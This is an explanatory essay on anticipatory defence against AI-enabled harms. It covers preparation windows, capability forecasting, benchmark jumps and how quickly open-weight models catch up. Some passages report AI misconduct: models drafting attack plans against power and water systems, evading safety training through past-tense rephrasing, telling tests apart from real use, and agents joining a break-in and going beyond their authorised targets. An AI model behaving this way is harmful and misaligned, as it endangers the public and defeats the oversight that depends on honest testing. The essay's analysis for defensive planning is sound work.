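# Foreseeing a threat before it is realised, and building defences in time

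## What the argument claims

Anticipatory defence means preparing for a harm that nobody has yet caused. Flood engineers and vaccine researchers do it, and it has become one of the organising ideas of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious damage. The argument for it concerns severe harm, which is harm so large or lasting that society cannot accept letting it happen once in order to learn from it. Supporters hold that people can usually foresee such a threat, that preventing it is easier than repairing the damage, and that defenders should therefore build defences before the threat is realised. Most of the AI cases are capability-enabled threats, which are harms that become possible only when a person or an AI system gains a particular ability.

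### One threat and its four dates

Suppose no AI model can yet guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, but forecasters conclude from rising test scores that one will be able to in about a year. This case and the intervals below are invented, but any capability-enabled threat that runs its full course passes through the same stages.

| Month | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forecasters can describe the coming ability well enough for engineers to design a defence | Threat foreseeable |
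| 12 | One developer's frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) has the ability; the developer restricts who may use it | Capability first exists |
| 21 | An open-weight model has it: anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it | Capability widely available |
| 27 | A novice uses such a model and blacks out a region | Harm realised |

A threat counts as "foreseeable" here only if the forecast is specific enough for an engineer to build a defence from it. A forecast that names the ability, the likely attacker and the kind of control system at risk meets this standard, but a general worry that AI will be bad for utilities is too vague.

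The preparation window runs from month 0 to the date on which someone could first cause the harm. That date comes before the blackout in month 27, by which time attackers had been able to act for at least six months and only luck or lack of interest had held them back. The window closes as early as month 12 if a thief steals the restricted model or a customer tricks it into helping. If the developer's restrictions hold, it closes at month 21, when the ability spreads (the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time left before such a spread an adaptation buffer). If the grid operator's lead time, meaning the time it needs to decide on a defence, build it, test it and put it in place, is 18 months, then an operator that starts at month 0 finishes at month 18, in time only if the restrictions hold. An operator that waits until the first capable model exists finishes at month 30, three months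 after the blackout.

The threat to real grids has already moved some way along this line. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, ran on ten AI models. Three commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2 per cent and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. Taken at face value, these results put the planning part of the ability past the second date and short of the third. But Frenos sells security, it gave the models information about their targets, and it ran every test in simulation. The models also sometimes skipped critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeni Şafak also describes a January attack on a Mexican water utility, in which the intruders used Anthropic's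 Claude to find the monitoring interfaces but failed to break into the operational controls.

Planning an attack and carrying it out are different skills, and evidence of whether an AI model can carry one out goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with industrial control equipment, but warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks. A later version of the model reportedly completed it in May. In October, Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that operators were running out of time. Some defenders are also using AI. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), American officials describe using it to find weaknesses in the grid and model how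 critical systems depend on one another.

### Observe and mitigate

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean roughly a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Developers of most new technologies use a method the researchers call "observe and mitigate" instead of forecasting threats, and the researchers think that is mostly right. A developer releases the technology in stages, each wider than the last, and watches for harm at each stage through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). When a harm shows up, the developer adds a stricter safeguard aimed at it.

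They favour this method because the risks of a new technology are hard to forecast, and safeguards based on bad forecasts can sacrifice large benefits without improving safety. They cite airline deregulation, which brought economic gains and did not make flying more dangerous. But the 1978 American deregulation lifted controls on fares and routes while keeping the safety rules, so it is better evidence about economic controls than about premature safeguards. The general point holds without this example, since people who design a safeguard after an incident can target what went wrong instead of guessing.

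For the grid, observe and mitigate would mean releasing the model, waiting for someone to black out a region, and then closing whatever hole the attacker used. Shah and colleagues reject the method for severe harm because observing the harm would mean letting the catastrophe happen. Any harm that happens regularly is not severe in their sense, so a self-driving car's crash does not count, given how often human drivers crash. The permanent destruction of humanity does count, and they leave society to decide about the cases in between. Whether a grid attack counts could depend on its scale. A local outage would probably not, since storms cut power to towns every year and utilities learn from each one, but an outage of several weeks across most of a country, with water pumps and hospitals failing too, could be severe.

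Their example of the alternative comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could find out by trying, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. This case was easier than the AI ones in at least two respects. The physicists had a theory from which they could calculate an answer, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model will enable a novice to do. The answer was also reassuring, so the precaution took some theorists' time and nobody had to build a defence.

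The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had used the same episode to make a point about probability. Physicists now know that the test could not have set the atmosphere on fire, but they had some doubt beforehand. Bostrom therefore counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people can only act on the best estimate they have at the time. He defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Trial and error cannot work against such a risk, since the first error would be final. Bostrom calls for foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs. He doubts that people are well equipped for this, because their habits and institutions developed in response to recurring dangers, such as epidemics,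 earthquakes and car accidents, and nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster.

Bostrom's version is logically tighter than DeepMind's but covers much less. No one would be left to learn from extinction, so the case against waiting needs no figures. A national blackout would leave almost everyone alive, and they would learn a great deal from it. The objection to waiting in that case is the harm the blackout would do, and whether that harm is too great depends on what prevention would have required. For everything short of Bostrom's final category, the argument therefore needs a claim about how the harm compares with the burden of prevention, as well as a claim about foresight.

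### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act before a harm occurs have to rely on limited evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition gave a stronger warning, in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reproduces, that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities took a sudden leap.

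Shah and colleagues accept the dilemma that research on future problems may produce safeguards that later turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. They sort risks by whether anyone can foresee how the dangerous capability would arise. If someone can, they propose research and safeguards now. If the capability is not yet foreseeable, they defer work on the risk until there is more evidence, because the worry may prove unfounded and safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how the capability arises. The first group includes AI-assisted cyberattacks, since AI had already found at least one unknown flaw in real software when they wrote. The second group includes AI systems that edit their own weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) and any new dangers a superintelligence might bring.

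Leaving some risks for later is sensible only if somebody notices each one in time. Shah and colleagues expect that such risks "will still be foreseen before they are realized in practice", provided that safety research speeds up along with AI research. They assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capability grows without large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. The first *International AI Safety Report* warned that a sudden leap could make waiting fatal, so the middle course in effect assumes that no such leap will happen.

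Part of the justification for deferring one of the risks, goal drift, is already out of date. Goal drift is the possibility that a model, by reasoning and learning while in use, revises its concepts so far that its goals change and its safety training no longer holds. Shah and colleagues set it aside partly because models seemed poor at learning new things on the fly. Their evidence included ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave that model a verified score of 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. Puzzle scores are indirect evidence, and the paper had other grounds for deferral, including a limit on how much step-by-step reasoning current designs can do, so the result is far from showing that goal drift is near. But the paper also advises continued monitoring of models' ability to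 learn on the fly, so by its own terms the question is due for review.

Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring could miss a dangerous capability until after release, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The threat is foreseeable before it is realised. A capability that arrived without warning, or that every test missed, would defeat this premise.
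2. Preventing the harm costs less than repairing it. This fails if the defence is so expensive, or the harm so unlikely or so easily mended, that paying for the damage would be cheaper.
3. A defence takes time to build. A safeguard that defenders could put in place within days of the first sign of trouble would be a counterexample.
4. The preparation window is long enough if work starts early. It is not if the lead time exceeds the window even for someone who starts on the first day.

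Therefore the work should start inside the window.

The third premise requires the lead time, *L*, to be well above zero, because otherwise defenders could simply wait. The fourth requires that *L* ≤ *W*, where *W* is the length of the window. So the argument covers threats whose defences are slow to build but can still be finished within the window. Control systems for power and water seem to have long lead times. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points to operators who are short of staff and money, and to the risk that testing or updating a system will interrupt a service that cannot be allowed to fail. In the invented case, *L* is 18 months and *W* is anywhere from 12 to 21, so whether the fourth premise is true depends on how well one company guards its model. Restricting access can delay the threat long enough for the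 operator to finish the work, though it does not protect the grid permanently.

The second premise depends on how likely the threat is to be real, because prevention takes resources either way, while repair is needed only if the threat was real. The Manhattan Project's fear of igniting the atmosphere was unfounded, so a defence against it would have been wasted, but the calculation was still worth doing. The conclusion that "the work should start" therefore need not mean installing expensive safeguards at month 0, especially since waiting has some value while evidence improves. Shah and colleagues describe less expensive first steps for a developer. It picks a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which it will require stronger safeguards, and prepares those safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach it. Because nobody can run the tests constantly, the developer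 also sets an alarm some margin short of the threshold, in months or in computing power, to leave time to finish the safeguards.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only what people ought to do. Bostrom observes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and that it happened anyway. In a milder case, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes how utilities were warned for years about their digital weaknesses and now face a wave of attacks that AI has made easier. For existential risks, Bostrom's explanation is partly that reducing them is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits, whoever paid. Similarly, a utility that hardens its network pays the whole bill, while the hospitals and water works that depend on it share the protection.

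## Whether dangerous capabilities can be seen coming

Whether people can foresee a threat from AI depends largely on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities make no large jumps relative to the inputs. If Shah and colleagues are right to assume this, a developer can extend the trend in its models' abilities and prepare for the next few steps. Otherwise, it would have to prepare for almost any ability to appear in any new model.

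The assumption relates progress to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so it doesn't predict when capabilities will arrive. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power takes models from useless to mediocre at some task. One company might need two years to assemble that much hardware and another only two months, but progress is equally continuous in both cases because the same input brings the same improvement. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave out calendar time because they think AI systems may come to do much of the research that improves AI, which would make research effort grow very fast. Abilities would then seem to leap when plotted against time, even though they might still rise as steadily as before with the combined effort of people and machines.

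This is a serious limitation for anyone outside an AI company. A grid operator that needs 18 months to build a defence still needs 18 months, however smoothly capability grows with computing power. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety work too. That could work for software safeguards, but it is less clearly an option for a utility that has to order equipment and schedule outages.

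### How much surprise is tolerable

DeepMind's approach can handle some unexpected jumps in capability, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Smaller jumps matter less because the harms in question involve carrying out complex plans, and a model that often fails at single steps will seldom finish one. Jumps are too frequent if developers cannot deal with each one at reasonable expense. A jump is too general if the model's skills all improve at once. If only one skill improves, the model's other weaknesses will probably still limit it in real tasks. For example, a model that becomes very good at finding software flaws may still lose track of a month-long operation.

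Allowing for occasional surprises is a problem when the potential harm is severe. A developer can recover from a rare surprise only if it is not catastrophic, so nearly all the reassurance has to come from the limits on size and generality.

Less predictable progress also requires wider safety margins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 per cent on some test. If forecasts are accurate to within 2 points, the developer needs safeguards ready for any model it expects to reach 68. If forecasts can be wrong by 20 points, it needs them ready at 50, perhaps a generation of models earlier, and sometimes they will turn out to be unnecessary. Crash programmes can deal with some surprises after they happen, but Shah and colleagues consider them too expensive to rely on generally. If progress were completely unpredictable, nobody could afford adequate protection.

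### The evidence in 2025

Shah and colleagues begin with the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group, had searched for sudden leaps in measures that people were trying hard to improve. It found several leaps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But because the group had searched so widely, its researcher Katja Grace concluded that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely. A plausible reason is that when thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. This reasoning is weaker for a change of paradigm, which could replace the whole set of smaller problems at once. Shah and colleagues concede that they would then have to rethink their approach.

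Scores on broad benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks) provide more direct evidence. Owen extrapolated overall scores on two large benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model they were predicting. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted well for the scores of many model families on eight benchmarks. The main factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. These results suggest that a sudden leap in all capabilities at once is unlikely. But with an error of 20 points, a developer can't tell whether its next model will stop just short of a dangerous level or go well past it.

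Performance on single tasks improves less predictably. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Shah and colleagues found that most reported cases involve gains of no more than 50 points. They also looked for leaps from guessing to above 90 per cent, the kind most likely to surprise a developer, and found only a few. GPT-3 made one on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems. GPT-4 made another on Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given what the bettor knew at the time. Training compute had grown more than tenfold in the first case and, by outside estimates, about tenfold in the second. When measurements are that far apart, even a smooth rise can look sudden. Ruan and colleagues later used their own method to predict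 some supposedly emergent abilities accurately. Successive models rarely differ in training compute by as much as a factor of ten, though it does happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many of the leaps instead to how researchers score the tests. If an answer has ten words and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, will score *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises evenly through 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6 per cent to 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, came from either all-or-nothing or multiple-choice marking. Measures that gave partial credit produced smoother curves.

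Shah and colleagues use this argument but do not fully trust it, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result and may choose the smooth measure only after they have seen the leap and looked for something that would have predicted it. Their doubt seems especially apt for dangerous tasks. Someone trying to grow a virus fails if even one step in ten goes wrong, so a fairly small improvement at each step could turn a useless assistant into a useful one. Defenders who can measure reliability at each step can estimate when the whole chain will start to work, but for some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, Shah and colleagues know of no straightforward alternative to the all-or-nothing measure.

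### Newer work on prediction

Later research has made the predictions more precise, mostly under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports 130 training experiments in which the logarithm of accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in the training budget. Each doubling of the budget shrank the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the same proportion. The law held for models of up to 17 billion parameters as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed.

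Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argued that no single family of curves fits all tasks, because some improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. They trained a neural network on the records of openly available models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for the usual S-shaped curves. The network also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

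Such results may not carry over to the frontier, where developers can change the mix of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models equally good at predicting their training text have similar abilities, even when researchers randomise the design of the network, provided the data mix stays the same. Even then, the effect of better text prediction on a particular ability is not always predictable, and some abilities get worse as prediction improves. Frontier developers also do more and more to a model after its initial training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that this later work makes models with similar training compute differ widely in performance.

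These studies measure progress against inputs, so they bear directly on approximate continuity, and they support it for smaller models trained with a stable recipe. Their success in predicting results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding does not establish that anyone can predict when a much larger model will be able to run a cyberattack.

### Two measures that moved fast in 2026

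ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for the assumption. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes it as a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI agent must work out without instructions. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.5% for the best frontier model. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported even lower scores for both of those models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, and nearly 100% with a custom adapter.

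| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and returns the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol mixes the two settings, a mistake TNW had also made in its own launch coverage. Comparing the models'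 scores in the standard column is fairer, assuming that ARC Prize did not change that harness between their tests.

Even there, Sol and Astra are 55 points apart, a larger gap than most of the leaps that Shah and colleagues found in the research literature. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The rise was clearly very fast in time, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it was also a jump relative to inputs, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers keep much of what they know about training to themselves. The public can see the date of each score but not all the computing power, data and research effort behind it, and so cannot test approximate continuity as DeepMind states it. The standard scores do not clearly exceed any of DeepMind's three limits, because Claude Opus 5 scored between Sol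 and Astra, Astra still fell well short of reliability with the standard harness, and the games test a narrow set of skills.

Progress on longer tasks also sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the horizon at 80 per cent success was about half an hour and had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would take a year and a half to reach three hours. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at three hours and six minutes. The half-hour figure came from research published in 2025, so the two measurements were more than three months apart, but progress was still faster than the trend. Here too the acceleration was in calendar time, which is compatible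 with approximate continuity.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview had already reached about that length at 50 per cent success. Beyond such a limit, nobody can tell a sudden jump in capability from steady progress. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) that was drafted mainly by language models and checked by people. ARC-AGI-3 reached its ceiling in about six months with the Provider Adapter.

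### How the forecasters did

Anyone planning a defence needs to know when a capability will arrive as well as the trend, and forecasters have a poor record on timing. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reviews a tournament FRI held in 2022. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

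The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least thirty. Over all the resolved questions, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and neither did the median of their forecasts. This mildly supports Shah and colleagues' recommendation to extrapolate trends, although the rule was helped by the many questions about things that change slowly.

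The most relevant study is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2025. FRI asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist estimated 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. But when FRI and its partner SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

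The specialists thought this ability would multiply the risk by five, but they expected it about five years later than it arrived. A health agency that had planned its defences around their forecast would have been late without realising it.

Later surveys also underestimated progress, but by less alarming amounts. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel to predict the best scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented under the post that the section had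 only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast for 2026 missed the result by about three problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 was out of date before it closed. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at 80 per cent success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of about 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

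None of this refutes approximate continuity, since these were all errors about calendar time. But the preparation window runs on calendar time too.

### Gains that arrive after release

A developer that forecast every new model perfectly could still miss new abilities in its old ones. A model's performance depends partly on elicitation, meaning the instructions, tools and software that people use to get the most out of it. Shah and colleagues point out that many studies of emergence hold these fixed to isolate the effect of scale, so they may understate the jumps that a new technique can produce. In an early example given by Bengio and colleagues, models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

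OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives a clearer example. OpenAI staff let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense long histories, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recorded a similar effect. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. TNW reported that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

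Nobody had to retrain either model, so this is the closest evidence from 2026 to a jump in capability relative to inputs. The standard harness may have been limiting the models, in which case the adapter only uncovered an ability they already had. That possibility matters for a theory of how AI progresses, but it hardly matters for defence, because an attacker will use whichever setup works best.

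A developer that finds such a technique can test its effects before offering it to customers. Shah and colleagues worry more about a technique that outsiders discover and that works through ordinary access to a model already on the market. Many users would then gain a capability that has never been tested for safety. The company could still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody could restrict an open-weight model. Forecasts of what a model will enable therefore have to allow for what people will later learn to do with it.

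### Threats that nobody thought to test for

A smooth trend is useful as a warning only if somebody is measuring it. DeepMind chooses what to measure by threat modelling, working out in advance how an attacker could use an AI system's abilities to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues say their approach should extend to new dangers as long as threat modelling identifies them in time. Bengio and colleagues doubt that testing before release can anticipate every failure, because people use the models in so many ways. Researchers have got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

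In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. In response, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Safety researchers had worried for years that agents might exceed their instructions, but OpenAI did not design this particular test until after the break-in.

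Shah and colleagues mention that dangerous abilities could also come from a system of many components, each easy to copy and harmless alone, rather than from a single frontier model. Tests of individual models could miss what such a system can do, and safeguards on one component would not help, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them.

Shah and colleagues rely partly on the public to find abilities that tests miss. They argue that even if a company overlooks something its model can do, its users will probably discover it collectively. This is a sensible way to learn about most abilities, but for the most dangerous ones it amounts to a return to "observe and mitigate", and the user who discovers the ability may be an attacker.

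### From an ability to its harmful use

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they moved from predicting test scores to predicting what people can do with AI in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the necessary materials for a series of tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in the cells. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

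Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted what percentage of novices would complete all three tasks. Their median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists did worst, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16. If the groups were of about equal size, there were roughly five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, a modest benefit from AI remains possible, but one as large as the forecasters expected is very unlikely. The results also don't show how far the much stronger models of 2026 would help a novice.

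In 2025, o3 could match expert virologists on a written test, but novices using models from the same year were apparently no better at laboratory work than novices without them. Carrying out an experiment takes manual skill and patience, which a written test does not measure. An epidemic would also require someone who wants to cause one and can obtain the materials. The forecasters seem to have allowed for these requirements. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, they put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7 per cent, up from 0.3.

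Before they saw the trial's results, their median estimate of that risk was 0.3 per cent, the same as the specialists' baseline in FRI's earlier study. Yet by then o3 had met the condition under which those specialists had said the risk would be 1.5 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the two panels had different members and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Still, it suggests that a test score can look more alarming as a hypothetical than once a model has achieved it. Defenders who plan to act on such a score should decide beforehand what else, if anything, would have to be true.

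## How long the preparation window lasts

In the invented grid case, 12 months passed between the forecast and the first capable model, and another nine months passed before an open-weight model had the same ability. The first interval depends on how far ahead forecasters can predict and how fast the leading developers move. The second depends on how quickly others catch up and how well the leaders guard their models.

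Better forecasting lengthens the first part by starting it earlier. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner gives the example of uplift trials, in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. A late forecast shortens the first part, sometimes to nothing, as when o3 matched expert virologists years before most specialists expected. Secrecy also shortens it for outsiders. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the British and American government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track models a company was using internally.

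Toner's adaptation buffer covers both parts, since it runs from a clear forecast until the capability is widely available. The preparation window can close sooner, because one attacker may get the capability before everyone else. Besides better forecasting, Toner favours modest delays to its spread, such as the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for some months before open equivalents appear. She does not think anyone can delay it indefinitely.

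### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

Toner's reason rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A policy can target whichever models are the best at the time, which she calls a frontier target, or every model that can do some particular thing, which she calls a fixed-capability target. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few companies can build one and a government can keep track of them. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. The ability to help a novice black out a region is a fixed capability, and it stays just as dangerous after better models appear.

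The cost falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and better training methods need fewer calculations for the same result. Suppose these two trends together cut the cost to a third each year (an invented rate). A model that cost $300 million would then cost $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with a budget of *B* can match a model that cost *C* after log(*C*/*B*) / log *r* years.

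In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect, meaning that more developers can afford a given level of performance. They also describe a performance effect, in which every developer gets a better model for the same money. In their example, a company that spends another $300 million after a year gets a model that would previously have cost $900 million. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and smaller ones follow as it gets cheaper. Defenders have a second part of the window only because the smaller developers get there later.

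Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

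However, judging the second part by training costs makes it look longer than it is. At the invented rate, a group with $10 million would have to wait about three years before it could afford to train its own copy of the $300 million model, but it would need no training budget if somebody else published the weights. So the second part usually ends when the first developer with enough money publishes the weights, whatever the attackers' budget.

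### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

The estimate depends heavily on the word "significantly", and four months is probably the short end of the range. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI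 released more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the outside companies hosting the open models run them badly.

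AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a more specific measurement for cyberattacks by comparing two open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

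AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The apparent narrowing since 2025 is hard to check because AISI has not published the earlier results for each model. Epoch AI's general measure moved slightly the other way, from three months to four.

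The same tests show how fast the price of a fixed ability can fall. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ, but only a very large pricing error could explain a 45-fold difference.

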